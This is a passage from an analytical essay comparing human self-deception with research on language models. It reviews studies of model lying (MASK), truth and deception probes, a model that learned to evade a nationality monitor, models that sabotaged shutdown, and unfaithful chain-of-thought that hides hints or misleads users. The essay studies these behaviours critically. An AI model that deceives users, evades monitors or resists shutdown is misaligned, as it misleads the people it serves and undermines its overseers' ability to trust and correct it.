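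Schwardmann and van der Weele also tested whether confidence makes people more persuasive. They gave participants imperfect feedback on their performance, so some became more confident by luck, and these people were better at convincing others. This supports part of the theory. However, the extra confidence came from the feedback rather than from self-deception, and the experiment compared these people with less confident ones. A skilled liar who feigned the same confidence might have done just as well.

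In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and van der Weele went outside the laboratory and surveyed experienced debaters at international competitions. The organisers assign each team a side at random, so any later difference in opinion between the two sides must come from the assignment. Debaters came to hold factual beliefs that favoured their assigned side, and were more confident that it was the stronger one. Neither an hour of hearing the other side's arguments nor a tenfold increase in the payment for accurate answers removed the effect. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies.

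The increase in payment makes it unlikely that the debaters were just saying what their side required. It is less clear whether they deceived themselves. A debater spends her preparation time thinking of arguments for one side, and someone who knows six good arguments for a motion and two against it has some reason to favour it. She should allow for having looked for only one kind, but she may fail to do so without any wish to believe her own speech. It is also a little odd on Trivers's theory that the effect persists, because after the debate she has nobody left to persuade and would be better off with an accurate view.

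### Self-deception without an audience

People also deceive themselves when they have nobody to convince. *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, an online essay, describes someone who has been playing a computer game all evening and knows he should go to bed, but tells himself that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that half an hour won't matter. Nobody would have predicted this behaviour from a theory about persuading others, though one could say that he is rehearsing his excuses for an imaginary audience. The essay adds that people often insist they did nothing wrong when an apology would obviously have served them better, so their self-deception makes things worse with a real audience.

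A defender of Trivers can reply that a habit may persist outside the situation that made it useful. People gesture on the telephone, for example, although gestures evolved among people who could see one another. The comparison is reasonable, but if every case of solitary self-deception is explained as a habit from social situations, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

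The essay itself proposes that self-deception has no benefit. In its account, the brain has an old system that looks for whatever will feel good soon and a newer one that plans further ahead. The old system tries out thoughts until one satisfies the newer system, and the player stays up. This explanation fits the computer game, but one reader objected in the comments that gamblers overrate their next lottery ticket without any quick reward, unless the belief itself is the reward. Another reader suggested that the brain searches for thoughts that feel good and so learns to avoid unpleasant ones. On that view, a pleasant belief can be its own reward, and self-deception needs no special explanation.

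The adviser experiments give this objection some support. In the urn game, clients saw only which product the adviser recommended, and 84 per cent followed the advice. They could not have noticed a nervous voice, so sincerity could not have made the advice more convincing. If some advisers deceived themselves, they more likely benefited by feeling better about taking the money. The confidence experiment suggests that an audience can increase self-deception, but people seem to deceive themselves without one too.

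### What a sophisticated liar could imitate

A liar who understood these tests could produce most of the same results, although some of them would cost him money.

| Test | What it can show | How a liar could produce the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Early or late news of a commission | That knowing the incentive early makes advice worse, through a wish or through inattention | Slant his advice only when he learns of the commission early, and give up the money otherwise |
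| Private coin flip | That some people in a group cheated | Cheat, then rate his decision as moral |
| Judging oneself under mental load | That a harsher judgement comes more easily than a kind one | Do nothing special, since excuses take effort for him too |
| Predicting a score after seeing the answers | That people credit themselves with a score they did not earn | Predict a high score and lose the payment for accuracy |
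| Private estimates before persuading someone | That expecting to persuade raises a person's confidence | Inflate the estimate and lose the payment for accuracy |
| Debaters' beliefs after random assignment | That arguing for a side shifts beliefs towards it | Report beliefs that match his side, at a cost that rises with the payment |

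## Can a language model lie or deceive itself?

Suppose the adviser's firm replaces him with a chatbot, which recommends fund A to a client and cites the low fees, although fund B would suit her better. Lying and self-deception both depend on what the speaker believes, so a language model can do neither unless it can have beliefs. Self-deception also requires something that functions as a motive.

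A language model breaks text into words and parts of words, called tokens, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. It transforms these numbers through many layers of computation, drawing on the earlier tokens, and then assigns a probability to every possible next token. Emily Bender and her co-authors concluded in 2021 that such a system is a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together without reference to their meaning. Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda only in the sense that Wikipedia does.

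Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that a system that predicts words could still have beliefs, because beliefs might help it predict them. For example, a system that has to complete thousands of sentences about African borders may do better with something like a map. Goldstein and Levinstein also defend the claim that models represent the world. Levinstein and Herrmann's argument shows only that models could have beliefs. Whether a particular model has a particular belief is an empirical question, which researchers have tried to answer by studying both what models write and what happens inside them.

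### Beliefs in what a model writes

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treat a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pressures it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent with that answer. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should name Paris when asked, and should also give directions to Paris when a traveller asks how to get to the capital. By this test, the chatbot believes fund B is better if it says so in a neutral conversation and also picks fund B when it draws up a savings plan.

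Levinstein and Herrmann give several reasons for caution. A model's answer about its beliefs need not depend on its internal states, because it only has to be the sort of answer that training favoured. We can compare what a person says with how he invests his money, but we have much less to compare when a model only writes text. Even a neutral question is a prompt that shapes the answer, so no wording can show what the model thinks independently of context. The test is therefore fallible, but it still has some use, because a belief that shows up in many unrelated tasks is harder to explain as a response to one prompt.

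### Beliefs in a model's activations

The other method uses a probe, a small program trained to read information from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers give the model statements they know to be true or false, record its activations, and train the probe to tell from them which statements are true. If the probe also works on statements about new subjects, they may hope it has found where the model represents whether a statement is true.

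Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a probe of this kind for Meta's LLaMA 30b. Using activations from the last layer, the probe correctly classified about 83 per cent of a set of scientific statements. When they tested a probe on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Training on the original statements and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy only to 53 per cent. The probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in the training examples but stopped doing so when the sentences contained a "not".

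They also tested a method that doesn't require anyone to label statements as true or false. It takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to make this quantity small:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first part penalises the probe unless its two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second pushes one number towards 0, so that the probe can't give 0.5 for everything. The probes did well by this measure but were only 50 to 57 per cent accurate. Many had learned to recognise which sentence contained the negation. One gave the positive sentences 0.97 on average and the negative ones 0.04, although only about half of each were true.

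These experiments used one model from 2023, and better training data might fix the trouble with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual objection is harder to answer. In any set of sentences that researchers can label with confidence, the true ones tend to share many other properties, such as being commonly believed or appearing in textbooks. A probe that tracks what most people believe could pass every test and then fail on the questions where the model disagrees with most people.

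Even a probe that tracked truth might not reveal a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle's stock tips are always wrong, so he predicts the opposite. His accurate forecasts come entirely from what the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle doesn't use them when he buys stocks. Similarly, the information a probe extracts from a model can be the model's belief only if the model itself uses it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives four requirements for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. If changing the activations that supposedly record the fund's quality didn't change the chatbot's savings plans, those activations would be a poor candidate for its belief about the fund.

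Newer probes that aim to detect deception directly have similar problems. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested two of them on material that involved no deceit, such as sarcasm or a deceptive line that the model had only been asked to translate. The probes often classified this material as deceptive.

### What could stand in for a motive?

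The firm might train its chatbot by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and give a high score whenever a client buys fund A. The chatbot gets no commission and may have no desires, but training disposes it to write whatever sells fund A. If that disposition produces the recommendation, it is the chatbot's motive in the sense of what actually moves it. The fees the chatbot cites may have played no part in the recommendation.

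*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a real system much like this, built by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues. One copy of a model summarised loan applications, and another copy decided on them from the summaries. The training data rewarded favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model came to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor and still influenced the decisions.

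Smith and colleagues point out that this model might have planned to fool the monitor, or it might only have learned a reflex of writing critically about some nationalities. They compare such reflexes with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then runs off to play. The dog may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it probably isn't acting on any idea of what the owner thinks. A bluffing poker player, by contrast, would change tactics if he thought his opponent had seen through him. To tell a plan from a reflex in a model, researchers have to vary what the model has reason to think about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

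A language model that writes a false sentence by reflex isn't lying, and it isn't deceiving itself either, because it need not believe the sentence. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, distinguish three possibilities for a model trained to say that the sky is green. It may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying; it may have come to believe that the sky is green; or it may produce the sentence by reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to misbehave, and for most found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

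The model that sincerely calls the sky green may be misinformed rather than self-deceived, if its training texts said the sky was green. To deceive itself, the chatbot would have to have figures that favour fund B, discount them because it is disposed to sell fund A, and then rely on the resulting belief even when no sale is at stake. This would be self-deception of the kind Mele describes. The firm could test for it by training a second copy on the same information without rewarding it for sales, then asking both copies to assess new funds in a neutral setting. If only the rewarded copy misread the figures, the reward would have biased its judgement as well as its sales talk.

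A rewarded disposition may not be a desire. "Self-deception" normally describes people who would be glad if something were true, and nothing in this training shows that the chatbot would be glad of anything. The term "motivated reasoning" has the same problem. But the client doesn't need to know what the chatbot feels to learn that being rewarded for selling fund A has shaped how it reads the evidence.

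In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments on motivated reasoning with ten models. In one of the original experiments, people who knew they would have to justify their party allegiance moved towards their party's position on an energy law. The researchers gave the models the same materials and compared the average responses across conditions. They found no strong positive correlation with the human results for any model, and several models declined to answer so often that the researchers could not make the comparison. This is weak evidence against motivated reasoning in models, because a reminder of party loyalty can hardly influence a model that has no party. The study did not test motives that the models might have acquired in training.

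### Lies and errors under pressure

Ren and colleagues built MASK to separate dishonesty from ignorance. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact, for instance by requesting a press statement for someone whom the truth would embarrass. In other prompts, the model answers a neutral question about the fact three times and, for yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions as well. If its neutral answers agree with one another but conflict with what it wrote under pressure, the model is counted as lying. If the neutral answers are consistent but wrong, and the model repeats them under pressure, it is counted as inaccurate but honest.

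Among ten leading models of the time, the share of lies ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but tended to lie more. Evasions and omissions did not count as lies, so a model could pass while concealing the truth. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether its earlier answer had been true. Its replies matched MASK's classification 84 per cent of the time.

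MASK clearly shows that these models could state a fact in one setting and contradict it in another, but it is less clear that the contradictions were lies. Under Ren and colleagues' definition, a liar must intend the hearer to accept the false statement, but they built that intention into the scenarios and did not test for it. Smith and colleagues object that a model told to act for a dishonest employer may be playing a part. Ren and colleagues tried to exclude obvious role-play, but a model that drafts a misleading press statement on instruction could still be writing as a human ghostwriter does, without itself trying to convince anyone.

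Smith and colleagues also found that a prompt sometimes seems to change what a model believes. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that offered new evidence, but pressure alone might change a belief. MASK could therefore misclassify self-deception. If a model came to believe the convenient claim while under pressure, it would be sincere at that moment, but MASK would classify its statement as a lie because the neutral questions would bring back the original belief. If training had made the model believe the convenient claim everywhere, MASK would record an honest mistake. The benchmark compares beliefs with statements, so it can't detect that an incentive has changed the belief.

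### A missing link in a chain

The pressure in MASK comes from the prompt. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, looked for deception that nobody had asked for or given a reason for. They told models who could contact whom, and asked whether one person could reach another. For example, if Lucy can contact Brenda, Brenda can contact Brandon, and Anna can contact Alice, then Lucy cannot reach Alice, because no link is given from Brandon to Anna. Some questions had a complete chain and others had one link missing. The number of people ranged from 3 to 80.

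One measure, the deceptive intention score, looks for a bias towards one kind of answer. In its simplest form it is

ρ = log [ P("yes" | complete chain) / P("no" | broken chain) ]

A model that is equally good at both kinds of question scores 0. If it answers correctly on 90 per cent of the complete chains but only 45 per cent of the broken ones, its score, ρ, is log 2 (about 0.69), which indicates a tendency to invent missing links. A negative score indicates a tendency to ignore links that exist. Wu and colleagues also reversed each question, asking whether Lucy *cannot* reach Alice, and combined the results so that any bias towards answering "yes" would cancel out.

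The other measure, the deceptive behaviour score, measures self-contradiction. After a long question about a broken chain, the model is asked a shorter one that depends on the same missing link. The score is the probability that it answers the long question wrongly and the short one correctly. Wu and colleagues treat the answer to the short question as the model's belief, since simple questions leave less room for invention. They accept that neither score is enough alone, and interpret the combinations as follows.

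| | No consistent bias | Consistent bias |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts itself | Guessing | Deception |
| Does not contradict itself | Truthfulness | Hallucination, or consistent error |

The study tested 16 models. For most, both scores rose as the chains got longer, and models that scored high on one tended to score high on the other. Of the four models the study examined most closely, OpenAI's o3-mini leaned towards ignoring links, and the other three leaned towards inventing them.

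A biased guess would produce the same pattern that Wu and colleagues conclude is deception by the models. Suppose an honest clerk assumes that a chain is complete whenever he loses his way in a list of 80 names. He would get many broken chains wrong, always by calling them complete, and then answer the short question correctly because he could follow it. He would score high on both measures without saying anything he believed to be false. The short question also comes after the long one, so a correct answer to it doesn't show that he had noticed the gap earlier.

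Another result from Wu and colleagues fits this explanation. When they added a remark that the user strongly suspected a path existed, the two models they report on became more inclined to invent links but contradicted themselves hardly more often. They infer that the length of the chain is the main cause of the contradictions. If so, the contradictions may be a better measure of difficulty than of dishonesty.

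### Where would self-deception go?

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, offer a classification that covers both studies. They count any output as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in its recipients, whether or not the model has beliefs of its own. They then classify deceptive outputs by what they misrepresent, whether they do so by fabrication, omission or misleading truths, and how far a goal directed them. This last scale runs from behavioural deception, a side effect of training such as an invented citation, to strategic deception, in which the model pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to achieve it, and chooses its words for that reason.

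Shi and colleagues list MASK, which covers fabricated claims about the world, among the benchmarks for strategic deception. But MASK doesn't test whether a model represents the false statement as a means to an end, so a high rate of lies on it doesn't meet their own standard for strategic deception. The broken chains also concern facts about the world, and they belong nearer the behavioural end, since a model can complete chains out of habit, with no objective beyond the answer.

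A survey of 50 benchmarks found that all of them test fabrication, nine test omission and only three touch on misleading truths. Most would therefore not test for the kind of deception Athanasius used when he truthfully told his pursuers that Athanasius was "not far away". This gap matters in practice because Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably mislead without saying anything false, which challenges detectors that look only for falsehood.

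Shi and colleagues classify rationalisation, or after-the-fact justification, as behavioural deception about reasoning, because training rewards plausible explanations whether or not they are accurate. Self-deception is harder to classify. Their scheme includes developers, evaluators and users as audiences, but not the model itself. Adding the model wouldn't be enough, because the distinction between behavioural and strategic deception combines two questions, whether a goal shaped the output and whether the model represents the output as misleading. Both answers are yes for a liar and no for an honest mistake. But if a reward for sales had led a chatbot to believe in fund A, a goal would have shaped its output even though it believed what it was saying. Shi and colleagues allow for intermediate cases in which weak goals partly influence an output, but a self-deceiver's goal may be strong.

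### Can a model report what moved it?

A rationaliser is wrong about his own motives, so the word fits a model only if the model has a view of itself that could be wrong. A model's statements about itself may be only plausible text, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain themselves by guessing what is plausible. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B yes-or-no questions about whether it had hidden goals or had been trained to conceal things. Across three sets of questions, it falsely confessed on 17 to 27 per cent. Such confessions, like a patient's agreement with his analyst, are weak evidence.

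Some models do better in tests where researchers know the right answer. In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to make choices, such as one flat or loan over another, using randomly generated weights for features like natural light and quiet. When asked how much each feature mattered, the models gave reports that tracked the weights they had learned. Random weights are hard to guess from common sense, so this result partly meets Nisbett and Wilson's demand that a report should beat a stranger's guess. Further training made the reports more accurate, including those about choices that the researchers had not trained. However, a model might learn a description of its preferences along with the preferences, without observing its own decisions.

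Also in 2025, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic tested whether models can do something closer to observing their own internal states. He found the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, inserted it into a model's activations, and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best models detected and named the concept in only about a fifth of trials, but they rarely claimed to notice anything when he had inserted nothing.

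In another test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's own answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he had also inserted the matching concept into its earlier activations, it was more likely to accept the word as intended, and could make up a reason for choosing it. The model seems to have checked the word against its earlier state, which is a limited kind of self-knowledge. A model can apparently be right about whether it intended something even when it confabulates the reason, as the patient P.S. did when he explained the shovel by the chicken shed.

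### Apes and language models

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute warn against describing models in human terms too readily. They compare research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers do not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers who had raised such animals like children took signing like this as evidence of language, and recorded the impressive examples without asking how often they would occur by chance.

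Herbert Terrace ended much of the excitement by recording every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim. The recordings showed that trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. In his longest "sentence", of 16 signs, Nim did little more than ask repeatedly for an orange. He may have learned only that signing a lot brought food. Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers studying scheming likewise rely too much on striking anecdotes, lack control conditions, and use words such as "intention" before ruling out more ordinary explanations. They don't deny that models might scheme, and say they want better evidence because the risk could be serious.

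Gupta and colleagues make a similar case with newer examples. Some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation, but later work traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish a task. Gupta and colleagues propose matching each claim to its evidence. A researcher may report that a model makes false statements at a certain rate, or that these statements mislead people in realistic use. To claim that the model makes false statements because of an aim, the researcher must change the supposed cause and show that the behaviour changes too.

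One reply is that this standard could delay action on a grave risk, as calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco. Gupta and colleagues answer that weaker evidence can justify monitoring and precautions, as long as nobody describes it as settled. Another reply is that words like "deception" help researchers know what to look for and help the public understand it. Gupta and colleagues agree, and ask only that each study define the word. This compromise is reasonable, although readers may still understand "lie" in the ordinary way even when a methods section defines it.

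The comparison with apes is also limited because models can be tested in ways apes cannot. Researchers who control a model's internals can run it again from the same starting point with one incentive removed, or alter a single internal pattern and see how its output changes. Terrace could do neither with Nim. This makes it easier to test whether words like "lie" and "self-deception" apply to models than to apes, and in some ways easier than with people. There is already a usable but imperfect test for lying, which is whether a model contradicts what it treats as true elsewhere. To justify "self-deception", researchers would have to show that an incentive changed what the model treats as true, which neither MASK nor the broken chains were designed to show.

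## Does a model's written reasoning show what drives its answer?

Researchers call the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer a chain of thought. It seems to give the client using the firm's chatbot something no human adviser could, a record written while the adviser was still deciding. If the chatbot recommends fund A because its training rewarded sales of fund A, she might hope to find some trace of this in its chain of thought.

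The record could mislead her in two ways. It might leave out what drove the chatbot's answer, as the rationaliser's account leaves out the commission. Or it might accurately record steps that are themselves biased towards fund A, as the motivated reasoner's notes would. Researchers use different experiments to test for omission and bias, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Hints that change the answer

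Researchers must know what caused a model's answer before they can tell whether its reasoning omits that cause. In a hint experiment, they supply the cause themselves, as the doctor did in Freud's story of the hypnotised patient and the umbrella.

Suppose a model picks B on a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask the question again, but add that a Stanford professor who is an expert in the subject thinks the answer is D, which the researchers know is wrong. If the model now picks D, the professor's opinion is probably the reason, because nothing else in the prompt has changed. The researchers then read the model's reasoning, which is faithful about this influence if the model wrote that it was deferring to the professor, and unfaithful if it argued for D from facts about the subject without mentioning the professor.

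The faithfulness rate counts only questions where the hint changed the answer, because otherwise there is no influence to report. If a hint changes 200 of 1,000 answers, and the model's reasoning cites the hint as a reason in 50 of those 200, the rate is 25 per cent.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method of testing models with planted cues to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that cues such as an expert's suggested answer swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned them. Similarly, shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study chose the stockings on the right but explained their choice by quality. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint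 tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they still mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

A model may acknowledge one kind of hint and not another. Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. One possible explanation is that only harmful hints conflict with the model's own working, so it has to deal with the conflict in writing.

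### Twelve open-weight models

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He asked each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning behind each changed answer depended on the hint.

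On average, the models' written reasoning showed what drove their answers in 69.7 per cent of cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended little on a model's size but did vary with the kind of hint.

| What the hint told the model about the wrong answer | Answers changed | Share whose reasoning credited the hint (per cent) |
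|---|---|---|
| The model itself chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9 |
| Tags attached to the question mark it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4 |

The lowest figure may exaggerate how much the models left out. Young tried each hint 5,976 times. His sixth hint, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed 186 answers, or about 3 per cent. Some of these changes may have happened by chance, because a model may answer differently when a prompt changes slightly. If chance produced 186 changes with each of the other hints too, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row. In those cases the hint would have had no influence, so its absence from the reasoning would not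 be an omission. Subtracting 186 cases would make little difference to the last row.

A second method of judging, which searched the reasoning for telltale words and used a panel of models only when it found none, gave very different results for the professor. By this method, 97.3 per cent of the reasoning acknowledged the professor, whereas Claude judged that 53.9 per cent depended on him. Many models apparently mentioned the professor and then presented the answer as their own conclusion. An adviser does the same if he tells his client about his commission but falsely insists that he based his decision on the fees.

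These choices make it hard to give a model a single faithfulness score. Young found a rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found for a model of that name. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier study, and that his judge counted more things as acknowledgment. In both studies the model often left out what changed its answer, but we can't tell from them how often it would do so for the firm's client.

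### What the model writes before and after it decides

A reasoning model writes out its thinking, which the developer may hide from the user, and then an answer that the user reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where the same 12 models had given the hinted wrong answer. In 55.4 per cent of these cases, words associated with the hint appeared only in the thinking. They appeared in both texts in 32.4 per cent, in neither in 11.8 per cent, and only in the answer in 0.5 per cent.

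The models differed greatly in how often they mentioned the hint in their thinking but left it out of their answer. Step-3.5-Flash, from the Chinese company StepFun, did so in 94.7 per cent of cases, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B in 19.6 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did not mention the hint in any of its 819 answers.

Much of this omission may be harmless. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and the most common pattern was a single-letter answer. A model that replies "C" hasn't given false reasons, because it hasn't given any. The word search was also crude. It counted "source" as a sign of one hint and "evaluation" as a sign of another, but both words could easily appear in long thinking for other reasons.

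Some answers are harder to excuse. On a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its thinking that high blood sugar encourages bacteria to grow, which supported option B. But it chose option D, the hinted answer, and told the user that diabetics produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to form a crust on the catheter. This explanation appeared nowhere in its thinking. GPT-OSS-120B once wrote in its thinking that it would not tell the user option D was false, "to avoid confusion", and then answered D.

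If we take the thinking at face value, these models resemble the liar and the concealer more than the rationaliser. In their thinking, they wrote down what influenced them, or that the answer was wrong, and then gave the user a different account. Young prefers a less sinister explanation for most of the omissions. Developers usually reward a model for a correct final answer, so it learns to use whatever helps in its thinking and to present the result cleanly. That training doesn't penalise disagreement between the two texts. This explanation is plausible, but Young did not test it. He also points out that thinking is generated text, not a direct view of how the model computes its answer. Even when a model's thinking acknowledges an influence, it could be wrong about what drove the answer, just as a person can be wrong about their own motives.

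### Three ways to write "0.8"

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to follow the computation itself in a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the model with components that people can interpret, such as one that becomes active for a particular number. They could then map which components affected which others as the model produced each word. They could check the map by changing the prompt and seeing whether the output changed as expected.

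Researchers gave a model arithmetic problems and found that it reached its answers in three different ways. In one problem, the model had to multiply the square root of 0.64 by five. A map of its internal computation showed it finding the root, 0.8, and then multiplying. The model wrote down the same steps, so its written reasoning was faithful.

Another problem replaced the square root with the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot work out on its own. It still gave a value, but the map showed no sign of a calculation that could have produced it. Lindsey and colleagues called this bullshitting, in Frankfurt's sense. The model wrote down a number because the solution needed one, whether or not the number was right.

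In the remaining case, the user asked about the cosine and said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that five times 0.8 is 4. The map showed that it had started from the user's 4 and worked backwards to find the number that gives 4 when multiplied by five. Anthropic's post on the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes this as choosing the result first and then finding steps that lead to it.

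In the written reasoning, the square root and the cosine look equally well calculated. The multiplication is correct both times, so a reader would have to work out the cosine to know that anything was wrong. The study gives stronger evidence than a hint experiment because it shows how the hint entered the reasoning as well as that it changed the answer. But the evidence comes from a few prompts and one small model, and Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether their method can reliably distinguish these ways of reaching an answer in ordinary use.

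The map also doesn't show that the model deceived itself about the cosine. A self-deceived model would keep treating 0.8 as the cosine when the user's answer was no longer in view, and a map of a single reply can't show whether this model would.

### Detecting the influence before the reasoning starts

If a model has settled on the hinted answer before it writes anything, its activations might show this. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for such signs in three small open-weight models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B). They asked each question with and without a hint and sorted the results into three main cases, shown below for a question where the hint favours B.

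| Case | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A | B |
| Resistant | A | A |
| Aligned | B | B |

Mirtaheri and Belkin call the model's behaviour in the motivated case "motivated reasoning". They kept only examples in which the model's reasoning didn't mention the hint, so in the terms used for the advisers, this is rationalisation.

A resistant case is easy to recognise because the model rejects the hint. Motivated and aligned cases are much harder to tell apart, because the model follows the hint in both and may give equally good reasons. The client has the same difficulty when her adviser recommends the fund that pays him.

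Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on thousands of examples whose category they knew. They compared the probes with a monitor, a second language model (OpenAI's GPT-5-nano) that read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer and judged whether the hint was responsible for the answer. They scored both by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen motivated case than to a randomly chosen case of the other kind. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50 per cent.

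A probe that read the model's activations before it wrote any reasoning separated motivated from aligned cases about as well as the monitor did after reading everything. A probe that read them at the end of the reasoning did better than the monitor, though only slightly for Llama. The early probe also had to pick out motivated cases from all the others, including the resistant ones, before there was an answer, which the monitor could not do. Its AUC for this task was between 65 and 82 per cent, clearly better than guessing, but the probe would produce many false alarms.

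Mirtaheri and Belkin conclude that activations reveal the influence of a hint more reliably than the written reasoning does. Their comparison favours the probes, however, because the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the monitor had only instructions. The monitor, GPT-5-nano, is also a small model, and a more capable one might have found more in the same text.

They also trained probes to recover which answer the hint had favoured. For Qwen, on questions where an expert supposedly endorsed one of four options, the probe was 99 per cent accurate at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell nearly to the 25 per cent expected from guessing in the middle, then rose to 95 per cent by the end.

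Mirtaheri and Belkin think the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. They usually recovered the hint with the probe even when the model was going to reject it, so the probe was not just reading the model's upcoming answer. The hint stayed in the prompt, where the model could use it whether or not the activations at a given word recorded it, so the dip in the middle doesn't mean the model had lost access to it.

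### Does the model know what a probe can read?

The probes' success doesn't establish that these models knew the hint had changed their answers and didn't say so. The probes could be detecting at least three pieces of information: that the prompt favours B, that the model is going to answer B, and that it would have answered A without the hint. Only the third is about whether the hint affected the answer.

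Recovering the hint from a model's activations shows at most that the model carries information about it, which is unsurprising because the hint was in the prompt. The probes that separate motivated from aligned cases need only detect whether the hinted answer conflicts with the one the model would otherwise have tended to give. Such a conflict could leave a trace in the activations without the model representing it as the reason for its answer. The early probe may need even less. Models switch answers most easily when they are unsure, so a probe could predict many motivated cases by detecting that a question is hard.

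Suppose a brain scan could predict which shoppers would choose the stockings on the far right because of their position. The researcher would learn from the scan that position influenced the shoppers, but we wouldn't conclude that the shoppers knew this themselves. The skin responses Gur and Sackeim measured raised the same difficulty.

Herrmann and Levinstein count a representation as a belief only if the system uses it, which suggests a better test. Researchers could alter the activations that the probe reads and see whether the model then explains its answer differently. If it does, there would be some reason to say that the model had information about its own motive and left it out. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether what their probes detect helps cause the behaviour. Until someone finds out, the omission is better evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful than that the model is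 insincere.

### An accurate record of slanted reasoning

A hint experiment works because researchers can remove the hint and ask again. They can't as easily remove what a model learned in training. The chatbot that learned to sell fund A has no sentence about commission in its prompt for its reasoning to mention or leave out. The client would see only comparisons of two funds that keep favouring fund A.

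Howe and Carroll (2025) created this situation deliberately in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They borrowed the notion of motivated reasoning from psychology and distinguished it from unfaithfulness. A model is faithful if it "says what it thinks", and its reasoning is motivated if it "thinks what it wants to think". So a model could write a perfectly faithful record of its reasoning and still mislead its readers.

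The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, and used reinforcement learning to give copies of it different tendencies. They rewarded one copy for complying with harmful requests. They trained each of the others to make one kind of recommendation, such as a small payoff now over a larger one later, or a safe option over a risky one. For each training question, the model wrote 16 responses with reasoning, and training made it more likely to write responses like the highest-scoring one and less likely to write responses like the lowest-scoring one. They repeated this for ten rounds.

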